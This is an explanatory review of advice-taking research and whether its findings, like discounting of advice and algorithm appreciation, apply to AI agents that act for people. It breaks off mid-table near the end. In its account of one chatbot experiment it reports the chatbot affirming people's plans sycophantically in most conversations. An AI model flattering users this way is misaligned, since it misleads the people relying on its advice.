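# Do findings about taking advice apply to AI agents that act?

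## How advice taking is measured, and what changes when the AI acts

Research on advice taking, a topic in the psychology of judgment, examines how far people change their opinion when someone else offers a different one. Since the mid-1990s, researchers have studied this mostly in the laboratory, using questions with numerical answers, and have settled on a standard procedure and measure. When AI systems began to offer estimates and recommendations, researchers used both to study how people rely on machines. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment in which people heard from one or several AI advisors, describes the procedure as widely adopted in research on human-AI decisions.

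In advice experiments, a person always makes the final decision. This setup fits an advisory AI, which only makes recommendations, better than an acting agent, which carries out its own decisions on a person's behalf. An acting agent might buy a ticket, send a message or change a file. People often use the advice experiments to predict how the public will rely on AI in general, including acting agents, but whether the findings extend that far is an open question.

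### The standard experiment

The set-up, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system, goes back to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). One party, the judge, makes the final decision after hearing from another, the advisor. "Judge" only means the one who decides, so the judge needs no special standing or training. In nearly all of this research the judge is a person, very often a student.

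*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) illustrates the procedure. Thirty undergraduates used computers to answer fifteen questions about the dates of historical events, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. For each question they typed a best estimate, plus a low and a high figure that they thought 95% likely to enclose the truth. They learned of a second round only after finishing the first. In that round they saw each question again, with their own earlier answer (1905, in the sample question) beside the estimate of "advisor K" (1830), and gave a final best estimate. The canal opened in 1869, so a student who averaged the two estimates would have been within two years of the truth.

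The advisors were other students. For each question, the computer drew one estimate at random from a pool of fifty that Yaniv had collected earlier. It labeled each advisor with a new letter, so no advisor could build a reputation. The students receiving advice never saw the correct answers. They earned one shekel, then worth about 30 US cents, for each final estimate that was more accurate than average, and nothing for their first estimates.

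Other studies vary the procedure. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, gave people a low, medium or high level of training on a judgment task, then tested them without feedback but with advice available. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how people weighted advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. In one of Yaniv's later studies, the computer generated advice by adding a set number of years to the student's first answer or subtracting them, so that Yaniv could control how far the advice was from that answer. The first answer was also the baseline for measuring the advice's effect.

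*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 articles from 2006 to 2020, about 82% of which used laboratory experiments. The typical participant works alone, decides within minutes, and gets advice from an anonymous stranger without choosing whether to receive it. Often only a performance-based payment is at stake.

### The weight of advice

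Three numbers come out of each question: the first estimate, the advice and the final estimate. Researchers combine them into the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of how AI suggestions sway judgments in computational pathology, credits the measure to Harvey and Fischer.

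Suppose someone plans to list a used bicycle for 400 euros. An AI suggests 500. The seller considers this and lists the bicycle at 430. The seller has moved 30 of a possible 100 euros toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.3. The weight would be 0 if the seller had stayed at 400, and 1 if the seller had gone to 500. A price of 450 would mean the seller gave both opinions equal weight.

The weight can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A seller who responds to the suggestion by listing at 520 gets a weight of 1.2, and one who drops to 390 gets −0.1. Such answers are uncommon; in Yaniv's first study, more than 95% of final estimates fell between the first estimate and the advice. If the AI suggests 400, the same as the seller's first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, even if the agreement has made the seller much surer of the price. If it suggests 401,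 a final price of 403 gives a weight of 3, which is why *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) cautions that the ratio can be unstable when the advice is close to the initial forecast.

Nor does a weight of 0.3 tell anyone whether the seller used the advice well. For that one needs a standard, and Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive one. They assume that the judge's and the advisor's estimates are independent and scatter around the true value in a bell curve, each with its own error variance. The best weight for the advice is then the judge's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If judge and advisor are equally good, that comes to one half. If the judge's variance is three times the advisor's, it comes to three quarters, and the seller should have listed at 475. (The theory needs a true value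 to aim at. A canal has an opening date, while for a bicycle one would have to pick something like the highest price a buyer would pay.)

By this standard, egocentric discounting means giving advice less weight, relative to one's own opinion, than its accuracy warrants. Yaniv's students were about as accurate as their advisors, but they gave the advice an average weight of 0.27 when a weight near one half would have served them better. But a low weight can be correct. If the AI's error variance were seven thirds of the seller's, the right weight for the AI's advice would be 0.3.

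When a question has only a right and a wrong answer, researchers follow the same steps but record who switches answers rather than how far they move. In *More Isn't Always Better*, participants read a person's profile and made a yes-or-no prediction with a confidence rating, saw the AI's prediction and its explanation, and then predicted again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, counts it as over-reliance when someone switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and as under-reliance when someone keeps a wrong answer although the AI was right. Applying these labels also requires a human answer from before the advice and another from after it.

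### When the AI lists the bicycle itself

When an AI agent handles the same sale, the fraction cannot be computed. The seller has told the agent to help clear out the garage, and it lists the bicycle at 500 euros without asking anyone about the price. The seller never settled on 400 or typed 430, so two of the three numbers are missing.

Recording a weight of 1 because the bicycle went on sale at the AI's price would count as full acceptance by a seller who never made a judgment. Asking the seller for a price beforehand would not fix the measure. If the seller answered 400 and the experimenter then let the agent list the bicycle at 500, the formula would return 1 whether the seller was delighted with 500 or thought it absurd. The weight would result from the experimenter's setup and would not measure anything about the seller.

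The seller's decision, if there was one, came earlier. Letting the AI act before seeing what it will do is a delegation choice, while deciding whether to use a particular output after seeing it is an adoption choice. People have different information when they make these choices. Someone shown a suggested price of 500 can check it against similar bicycles, but someone handing over the sale can only consider what they know of the agent, how clear their instructions were and how much a bad sale would cost them. A delegation choice can also cover much more, including the price, the photographs and the reply to a buyer who offers 350.

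People can make both choices about the same job, for instance by handing over the sale and asking to see the price before it goes live. They can also make neither, as when a seller does not know that the agent can set prices and so has not really delegated the price.

### Between advice and action

Most real systems sit somewhere between a suggestion on a screen and an agent that nobody watches. For the bicycle, the main arrangements look like this:

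| Arrangement | What the AI does | What is left for the seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | Suggests 500 | Setting the price |
| Proposal and approval | Prepares a listing at 500 and waits | Accepting or rejecting it |
| Action unless vetoed | Announces that the listing will go live in an hour | Objecting in time |
| Action, then report | Lists at 500 and sends a notice | Undoing it, if that is still possible |

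The second row contains an approval step, where a person must accept or reject a proposed action before it happens. This restores part of the judge's role. The seller sees the proposed 500 and decides whether to adopt it, but usually without having worked out a price first. Even if the form lets the seller change the figure to 430, the weight of advice remains unknown. It is 0.3 for a seller who would have said 400, 0.5 for one who would have said 360, and 0 for one who already had 430 in mind.

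An approval step does not guarantee that the person approving keeps control. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) borrows a distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, which is the official right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A system that picks the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even where managers keep the formal sign-off. A seller who sees only one finished listing, with a price stated confidently and a green button to approve it, is in much the same position as those managers.

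A veto reverses the default, so the computer acts unless the human stops it within a limited time. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) places this arrangement sixth on a ten-step scale. If the seller does nothing, the listing goes up, and the record is the same whether the seller agreed with the price or never saw the notice. If the AI only reports after acting, the seller can only decide whether to reverse the action, which may no longer be possible once a buyer has paid.

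*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases a similar scale on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback and direction but can no longer take over. An approver is consulted only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and rubber-stamp requests. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

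They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. A very capable agent can stop and ask before every step, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. So "advisory" and "acting" describe how an agent is set up, not what kind of model it is. The same agent could list anything under 50 euros for sale on its own, ask before listing the bicycle, and only give an opinion on the car.

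### What researchers mean by "delegation"

The literature uses these terms inconsistently, and "delegation" is the most confusing. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) distinguishes consulting an AI, where people keep full say over the final decision, from delegating, where they transfer authority to the system. This distinction is close to ordinary usage, but the paper's examples of delegation include adopting an answer that the AI has proposed and accepting a line of code that an editor suggests. In both cases the person sees the output before accepting it, so these are adoption choices.

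Their own experiment looks more like delegation than advice taking. On each trial, 240 participants chose whether to answer a question themselves or "let the AI answer for you", and the procedure mentions the AI's answer only in the feedback afterwards. But the abstract describes the choice as accepting the AI's output or acting independently, so someone who read only the abstract would probably classify the results as advice taking.

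Others define delegation much more strictly. For Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, it involves a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, along with clear roles and boundaries. By that standard, a programmer who accepts a suggested line of code has delegated very little. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) applies the word to organisations, which need a policy for when an AI's recommendations should carry authority and when an independently validated process should. It expressly distinguishes this from whether people accept algorithmic advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) avoids much of the difficulty of defining delegation by asking participants separately about consulting an AI, having it draft something and having it act on their behalf.

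When comparing studies, then, it is safer to ignore the label and check what the person had seen at the moment of choosing.

### The evidence

In experiments on advice taking, a person called the judge receives advice and then makes the decision. The findings may not all hold when the person can only veto what an AI does, or is not involved. Some of the experiments compare human with algorithmic advisors, and two terms come from that work. Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person. Algorithm aversion means relying less on an algorithm than on a person or oneself, even though the algorithm is at least as accurate.

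Experiments on delegation study the earlier choice of whether to hand a decision over at all. They can measure the control premium, which is the expected payoff people give up to keep a decision for themselves. The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment in which the same AI advises in one condition and acts in another. Surveys measure what people say they would let an AI do, and records of deployed agents show how closely people actually supervise them. Other experiments swap the roles, so that the AI is the judge and receives the advice.

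## What experiments on advice taking have found

Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, list three very robust results from judge-advisor experiments. People give more weight to better advice when they have some indication of its quality. They give their own opinion more weight than it deserves. If the advisor is independent and means well, taking the advice makes people more accurate.

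Schultze and colleagues found that advice on one question can also improve people's answers to later ones. They had students estimate flight distances between European capitals, some with advice and some without. Students who received advice, particularly good advice, went on to make better estimates of new distances before seeing any advice about them. For example, a sensible figure for London to Rome gives people a better idea of how far Paris is from Madrid. The students learned even when nobody told them how accurate the advisor was.

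### How far people move

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 129 separate samples totaling 17,296 people. The average weight of advice was 0.39, below the 0.5 that an equally good advisor deserves.

The true average weight may be lower still. Bailey and colleagues found signs of publication bias, with about eight studies apparently missing from the low end. Researchers also usually record a weight of zero, rather than a negative one, when someone moves away from the advice, which pushes the average up.

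Bailey and colleagues found that the description of the advisor made more difference than anything else they compared. People moved 32% of the way toward advice from advisors whose description suggested low quality, such as novices. They moved 37% of the way when the description was neutral, often just "other participants", and 48% when the advice came from experts or was the average of many people's estimates. Correcting for missing studies lowers these figures to 29%, 36% and 41%. Even 48% may be too little, since an expert who knows more than the judge should get more than half the weight.

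The kind of question mattered only when the description was neutral. People then moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with one correct answer and 55% on forecasts and matters of opinion. The judges' age and gender, and how individualistic their country was, made no detectable difference, although very few samples included children or people over 65.

Bailey and colleagues also conclude that how much advice people take depends on how accurate they think it is, and not on its actual accuracy. Their evidence that actual accuracy doesn't matter is thin. They could establish it for only 35% of the results, so they left it out of the model that tested the predictors against each other. When they tested it by itself, it did predict how much advice people took. Schultze and colleagues also cite earlier work in which judges with no information about the advisors could still tell very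 good advice from very bad, probably because the very bad advice was implausible.

So a label alone can influence whether people take advice, and in many of these experiments they have little else to judge the advisor by. They may therefore ignore a good advisor who was described modestly, or follow a poor one whom the experimenter called an expert.

### Why people prefer their own opinion

Yaniv explains egocentric discounting by proposing that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for the advisor's. A student who dates the Suez Canal to 1905 can remember thinking about steamships and empires, but sees no reasons for advisor K's answer of 1830. If people weight an opinion by the evidence they can see for it, they will usually favor their own. This fits two of Yaniv's results. Students who knew more about a topic discounted advice more heavily, and students gave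 advice less weight the further it was from their own answer.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, tested what happens when people cannot have their own reasons for an estimate. They asked 67 undergraduates to estimate the calorie content of various foods. Half the students saw the name of the food, made an estimate and then saw five other people's estimates. The other half, who were "blindfolded", saw a letter in place of the food's name, along with six estimates from people who had known what the food was.

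Students who knew the food kept exactly their first answer in 52.5% of cases. Blindfolded students, who did not know the food, adopted the first estimate on their list in only 12.3% of cases and gave all six estimates roughly equal weight. The blindfolded students were also more accurate.

In a follow-up with 89 students, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel did not ask for a first estimate. Students who knew the food still strayed 69 calories from the average of the six estimates, compared with 43 for blindfolded students. Apparently people form a private opinion unasked and then prefer advice close to it, so the bias does not depend on having typed a number and wanting to stand by it.

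The blindfold experiments show that having an opinion interferes with using advice. They do not show that access to reasons is the cause, and in the thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery cites an experiment by Soll and Mannes (2011) that suggests it is not. Soll and Mannes collected people's first estimates and later showed each person their estimate beside an advisor's. On some questions they secretly swapped the labels, so that people saw their own number as the advice and the advisor's as their own. If people were relying on their reasons, they should have preferred their real estimate under either label. Instead they gave more weight to whichever number was labelled "own". A defender of Yaniv could reply that people who had forgotten their number had probably forgotten their reasons too.

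The swap fits better with a simpler idea, that people think they are better judges than the average advisor. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found direct evidence of this belief, as their participants were more confident in an estimate they had yet to make than in one by a fellow participant with the same information. The belief also seems to weaken on difficult tasks, where people tend to underrate themselves. Gino and Moore (2007) found that people take more advice when a decision is difficult. Jaquiery adds that the belief may be correct, because advisors do not have to live with the result and so may put less thought into their answers than judges do.

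Discounting advice could also be a sensible precaution. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* makes the evolutionary argument that a person's own mind works for that person's benefit, whereas other people may try to mislead them. Jaquiery argues that psychologists have called discounting irrational because they looked only at the experiment, while participants bring habits from a world where trusting too easily can do great harm.

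Jaquiery tested whether people adjust their caution by having participants date historical events with help from two advisors. A computer generated both advisors' answers in the same way, but the instructions said that one advisor would always give the best advice possible and that the other might sometimes try to mislead participants. Participants rated the honesty of each piece of advice before giving their final answer.

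Participants were quicker to call advice deceptive when it came from the suspect advisor. Even when they rated the advice honest, they gave it an average weight of 0.48, against 0.67 for the trusted advisor. Discounting nearly disappeared with the trusted advisor, as participants moved about 0.94 of a year further for every extra year between their own answer and advice they rated honest. A second experiment used a different advisor on every question, drawn from a trustworthy or a less trustworthy group, and found a smaller gap, with average weights of 0.55 for the trustworthy group and 0.44 for the other.

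These experiments were small, with 17 and 46 people in the analysis, and the dating task is hard enough to make people take a lot of advice anyway. They show that suspicion lowers the weight of advice. They don't show whether suspicion also explains ordinary discounting, in experiments where nobody mentions deception and the advisor is just another student, and Jaquiery calls that link speculation. The three explanations are compatible, and no experiment described here measures how much each contributes.

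### Reputation and responsibility

Most experiments give people an advisor they know nothing about, but Yaniv and Kleinberger studied how an advisor's reputation develops over repeated dealings. People formed an impression quickly, and an advisor could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. Yaniv and Kleinberger attribute this to risk aversion, because they think people give more weight to the danger that an average advisor will give bad advice than to the chance of good advice, and so treat average advisors much like bad ones.

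Bailey and colleagues think reputations are also uneven when people have only a description of the advisor, because neutral advisors got barely more weight (37%) than poor ones (32%). Their argument depends on treating these weights as equal, as they do in their discussion, but in their statistical model a low-quality description made a small but significant difference (p = 0.037). The evidence for uneven reputations is better when people deal with an advisor repeatedly. That evidence resembles the finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

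People also take advice for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In Harvey and Fischer's experiment, even well-trained judges took some advice from novices, as if they were reluctant to reject help. Judges at every level took more advice from people with more experience than themselves, and how much they took depended on the difference in experience, as one would expect if they were trying to improve their answers.

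Experienced judges took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments as on others. Harvey and Fischer suggest that these judges wanted to share responsibility when a mistake would have serious consequences. The most accurate weight to give advice doesn't depend on the stakes, so the doubling needs an explanation other than accuracy. But people may also pay closer attention to advice when more depends on the answer, which would look the same in the data.

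### What an average weight hides

Suppose ten people each plan to list a bicycle for 400 euros, and all of them hear a suggestion of 500. If seven stay at 400 and three switch to 500, the average weight of advice is 0.3, even though no individual's weight is 0.3. The average is also 0.3 if all ten list at 430.

*Seeking advice*, a paper on how people sample advice, reports that people combine their own estimate with the advice in only some cases, citing Soll and Larrick (2009) among others. In Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's experiment, students who knew what the food was left their answer unchanged more than half the time.

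Himmelstein's dual hurdle model deals with this by splitting the response into two steps. The judge first chooses whether to decline the advice (a weight of 0), adopt it (a weight of 1) or compromise. Only a judge who compromises then has to settle on a weight in between. The average weight is therefore a mixture:

average weight = share who adopt + (share who compromise × their average weight)

If 45% of people ignore the advice, 15% adopt it fully and 40% compromise at a weight of 0.5, the average weight of advice is 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35. A group in which everyone compromises at 0.35 has the same average. The first group's average would rise if fewer people ignored the advice, more adopted it fully, or those who compromised moved further toward it. The average alone can't distinguish these changes.

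*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues presented in 2026, applied the model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Overall, compromise was the most common response. Many people declined the advice, and outright adoption was fairly rare. But responses varied a great deal between studies and between people, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

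In Jaquiery's experiment with changing advisors, suspicion seemed to work mainly by making people disregard advice completely more often. Once they had accepted a piece of advice as honest, they treated it fairly normally. An average over all the questions would have made people look generally reluctant to change their answers.

### When the advice comes from an algorithm

Logg and colleagues tested the common belief that people distrust algorithms. Earlier studies had often asked people to choose between an algorithm's judgment and their own. People discount advice from anyone, so those who preferred their own judgment might have done so for reasons unrelated to algorithms. Logg and colleagues therefore gave everyone the same number and varied only the label, telling some people that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both labels were truthful because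 the numbers were averages of earlier participants' guesses.

| What people estimated | Participants | Weight when labeled "algorithm" | Weight when labeled as other people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much one stranger would like another as a date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

People gave the algorithm more weight than human advice every time, even when predicting romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues showed the dating task to 119 researchers, recruited largely through a mailing list for the study of judgment and decision making, and asked them to predict the result. On average, the researchers wrongly expected human advice to get 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's. In another experiment, 39 of 52 people who could pick their advisor chose the algorithm over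 another participant.

In Experiment 3, 403 participants had to rank a US state by its number of departing airline passengers, and earned a bonus for accuracy. Before seeing the facts about the state or making an estimate, they chose whose answer would determine the bonus. When the alternative was another participant's answer, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

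Algorithm appreciation was weaker in that experiment, but two thirds of people still preferred the algorithm's estimate to their own. On average, they also had more confidence in it. Logg and colleagues conclude that earlier reports of algorithm aversion may partly reflect people valuing their own opinions too highly.

The choice in Experiment 3 is closer to delegation than to advice taking in the usual sense, because participants committed to the algorithm before seeing its answer and could not adjust that answer afterwards. Logg and colleagues had to drop the weight of advice as a measure, since people cannot advise themselves. Yet people often cite the experiment together with the others as one finding about algorithmic advice.

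How much people relied on an algorithm's advice also depended on who they were. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 professionals in US national security, many of whom made forecasts in their jobs. The questions included whether Britain would trigger its exit from the European Union by July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from human forecasters. The professionals heavily discounted both, which made their forecasts less accurate. Expertise may not fully explain the difference, because the groups also differed in many other ways (for example, 67 of the 70 professionals were men).

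People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described the human advice as one person's guess and the algorithm's as based on the guesses of 314 people. The right weight was about 0.5 for the person's advice and close to 1 for the algorithm's. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they showed algorithm appreciation but fell much further short of the right weight with the algorithm.

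### Experiments with newer AI advisors

The "algorithmic" advice in those experiments was little more than an average given that label. Later work uses real predictive models, live chatbots and labels such as "personal AI", and it suggests that people don't simply like or dislike advice from machines.

In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, 69 people played city managers who had to forecast things like the number of applications to a grant program. They received advice that appeared to come from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but the researchers had fixed all the recommendations in advance. The single weight on advice that best fitted everyone's changes of mind was 0.65 for the city's AI and 0.55 for both the personal AI and the human expert.

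They also calculated each person's ordinary weight of advice. The averages were 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44, which reverses the order. This happens because the fitted weight depends much more on rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast. For example, if a person does not move in a round with a gap of 10 but moves 60 in a round with a gap of 100, the ordinary weights are 0 and 0.6. Their average is 0.3, while the best-fitting single weight is about 0.59.

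People rely most on the city's AI by one of these calculations and least by another. The data are not enough to tell whether they rely on it more or less than on the other sources, because the uncertainty ranges for the fitted weights overlap widely and each source advised on different tasks in a fixed order.

When both AI systems gave advice at once, people still gave weight to their own first forecast. The fitted weights were 0.35 for that forecast, 0.37 for the city's system and 0.28 for the personal assistant.

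The game also tested whether people bother to get the advice, which most advice experiments leave out. In ten of the rounds, participants had to type a code under time pressure to see what the personal AI recommended. They obtained the recommendation in about half the rounds with a four-character code and a quarter of those with a ten-character code. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it, and three obtained it every time. Weight of advice doesn't capture this, because it can be calculated only for people who have seen the advice.

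People may expect an AI advisor to be more accurate without relying on it more. *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* compared advice from algorithms, human experts and human-in-the-loop systems, which combine an algorithm's output with human judgment. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not give their advice more weight. When the experimenters stated how accurate each source was, people used the more accurate ones more, whatever their type. This agrees with Bailey and colleagues that descriptions of an advisor influence how much people use its advice, but suggests that a vague claim of quality has less effect than a stated accuracy figure.

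A judge needs to know which advice to use, as well as how much to use overall. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed ten datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. All were either-or decisions, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous, a video was a deepfake or an offender would be rearrested. The AI disagreed with the person's own judgment in about a third of cases.

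People usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed, though they followed good advice somewhat more often than bad. They switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right, and 20% of the time when it was wrong and they had been correct.

To separate these two tendencies, Berger and colleagues used signal detection theory, a standard method for analyzing how well people tell one kind of event from another. The hit rate *H* is the share of correct advice that people follow, and the false alarm rate *F* is the share of wrong advice that they follow. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve:

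discrimination = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

reluctance = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

A discrimination score of 0 means that people cannot tell good advice from bad. Someone who followed 84% of the good advice and 16% of the bad would score about 2. The pooled rates of 34% and 20% give a discrimination score of about 0.43. They also give a reluctance score of about 0.63, where 0 would mean no general leaning for or against the advice.

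How much people would gain from taking more AI advice depends on the task. In a dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people did barely better than chance, so following it more would have helped them a great deal. With book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so they would have gained much only by better judging when the AI was wrong.

Berger and colleagues also tested having a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settle each disagreement. This person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, twice the rate at which people accepted the same correct answer as advice. People could often find the right answer, but those who had already formed a different view often didn't accept it from the AI. But the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time. People and AI systems tended to make mistakes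 on the same cases.

Four of the datasets included versions in which the AI explained its answer. If people discount advice because they cannot see the reasons for it, as Yaniv proposed, explanations ought to help. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall change in either discrimination or reluctance. This is only weak evidence against Yaniv's account, because many of the explanations were just highlighted words or heatmaps. Several of the advisors were also simple statistical models, which were far less capable than current chatbots and produced much less text.

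In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) used a current chatbot, ChatGPT-5.5. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some got no advice. The experiment involved 572 people, including the human advisors.

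People rated the chatbot much more highly than the human advisors, finding it more rational and trustworthy and its advice more convincing and of higher quality. It wrote about 525 words per conversation, against 65 for a human advisor, and gave reasons for its recommendations far more often. It was also more sycophantic, affirming the person's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors.

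None of this showed up in the donations. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. The amount people planned to give before the chat strongly predicted the amount they gave after it. However, the evidence that the chatbot had no effect is weak, and it may have modestly reduced giving.

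One explanation is that both kinds of advisor gave much the same advice. When asked directly how to split the money, the chatbot gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, it suggested giving £36.70 on average, close to the human advisors' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the chatbot had adapted to the people it was talking to. Because the advice was so similar, the experiment cannot show which kind of advisor people would have followed if the two had disagreed.

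## What each finding assumes about the person who decides

Most people in advice experiments had their own opinion, saw the advice, could choose any answer between the two and made the final decision. In some studies they also learned afterwards who had been right. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) distinguishes advice from delegated control by this kind of freedom, because someone who receives advice can reject it, combine several reports or impose conditions. With an acting agent, some or all of these features are missing, so a finding carries over only if it did not depend on the missing ones.

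The table shows what five of the findings need. "Sight of the advice" means seeing it before the decision takes effect.

| Finding | Prior human estimate | Sight of the advice | Room to compromise | Final say | Feedback after each decision | Prediction for an acting agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People discount advice | An opinion, even an unstated one | Yes | No | Yes | No | No discounting of single actions, but perhaps reluctance to delegate |
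| People give better advice more weight | Only to spot bad advice by its content | Only to spot bad advice by its content | No | Yes, or a choice about delegating | Only if nothing else indicates quality | More delegation to agents with a good record, but no filter on single actions |
| Errors damage an advisor's reputation | No, though it helps | No, seeing the result is enough | No | No, a say in future use is enough | Yes | Withdrawal after visible errors, none after hidden ones |
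| Averaging improves accuracy | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No gain unless the agent uses the person's estimate |
| People share responsibility for important decisions | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Either more delegation or less |

### Why the findings need these conditions

Discounting advice depends on having one's own opinion. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, found that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates, even though the feedback about past accuracy was identical.

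It also matters when people form their own opinion. In a third calorie experiment, with 92 participants, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel showed everyone five other people's estimates. People who knew the name of the food from the start were off by 78.2 calories on average. Others first answered from the five estimates alone and were off by 63.9. When they then learned the name of the food, they changed about 80% of their answers but were still off by only 66.2.

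A seller who delegates pricing to an agent, or is only asked to approve its price, may have no price of their own to prefer. The calorie experiment suggests that sellers asked for approval would discount the agent's price less than judges in a standard experiment discount advice, although its participants saw five estimates from people rather than one proposal from a machine. Sellers who generally prefer their own judgment could still refuse to delegate in the first place, and experiments on the control premium measure this kind of refusal.

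Yaniv's students tended to give less weight to advice far from their own answer. This is a crude defense against absurd advice, and a delegator doesn't have it. Delegation is also a yes-or-no choice, whereas people can give an advisor slightly more weight when the advisor gets slightly better. A small improvement in an agent may leave most people's choices unchanged and lead the few who were undecided to hand over everything.

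Errors can hurt an advisor's reputation only if people find out about them. A judge who learns the right answer can compare it with both the advice and their own first estimate. But a seller whose agent sold a bicycle for 500 euros in an hour may be pleased and never learn that someone would have paid 560.

Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisors lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one, and this imbalance could well be worse for agents that act. A judge who has lost faith in an advisor still sees the next estimate and may notice that it is good. A seller who takes the job back from an agent no longer sees its prices, so the agent cannot regain the seller's trust by setting good ones. This is a prediction based on the set-up. An agent would avoid the problem if it could still suggest prices while the seller did the selling.

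Averaging works because two people's errors partly cancel. Single estimates in Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's calorie study were off by 91.2 calories on average, averages of two by 74.1 and averages of six by 55.2. An agent could do the averaging instead of the person. When listing a bicycle for sale, for example, it could ask the seller for a price, average that with its own estimate and use the result. But many of an agent's actions, such as sending an email, have no midpoint.

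The finding on responsibility is the hardest to apply to AI agents that act. Harvey and Fischer suggested that experienced judges took more advice on the most important judgments to share responsibility. A judge can keep the decision and still point to the advisor if it goes wrong, but a delegator has to give up control to hand over more of the blame. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites research suggesting that people may be especially reluctant to delegate morally weighty decisions, but also that delegating can shift accountability. High stakes could therefore make people delegate more or less, and experiments on advice cannot show which.

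### Is delegation just a weight of 1?

It is tempting to put delegation on the same scale as advice, at a weight of 1. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* does this for organizations, which carry out a blend of what the AI recommends and what an independently validated process recommends:

executed decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

At α = 0 the organization follows its own process, and at α = 1 it delegates fully to the AI. The paper tests its approach on historical market data. Blending makes sense for investments, since a fund can buy 30% of what the AI suggests.

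A weight of 1 does describe the outcome of delegation correctly, because the price that goes live is the agent's. This makes it possible to calculate when delegating gives more accurate results than taking advice. Let J be the expected squared error of the person's own estimate and A that of the agent's. Assume, as Bednarik and Schultze do, that both estimates are right on average and that their errors are independent. Someone who gives the agent's advice a weight of w has an expected squared error of

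(1 − w)²J + w²A

With w = 1 this is simply A, the error under delegation. Delegation is therefore more accurate when

A < (1 − w)²J + w²A

Subtracting w²A from both sides gives (1 − w²)A < (1 − w)²J. Since 1 − w² equals (1 − w)(1 + w), for any weight from 0 up to but not including 1 this simplifies to

A / J < (1 − w) / (1 + w)

In the bicycle example, the true value is the highest price a buyer would pay. If the seller's own prices are typically off by 20 euros, J = 400. If the seller also gives advice a weight of 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.7 / 1.3, or about 0.54, so delegation does better only if A is below about 215. The table compares an agent that is typically off by 12 euros (A = 144) with one that is typically off by 16 (A = 256).

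| Who sets the price | Expected squared error if A = 144 | Expected squared error if A = 256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The seller alone | 400 | 400 |
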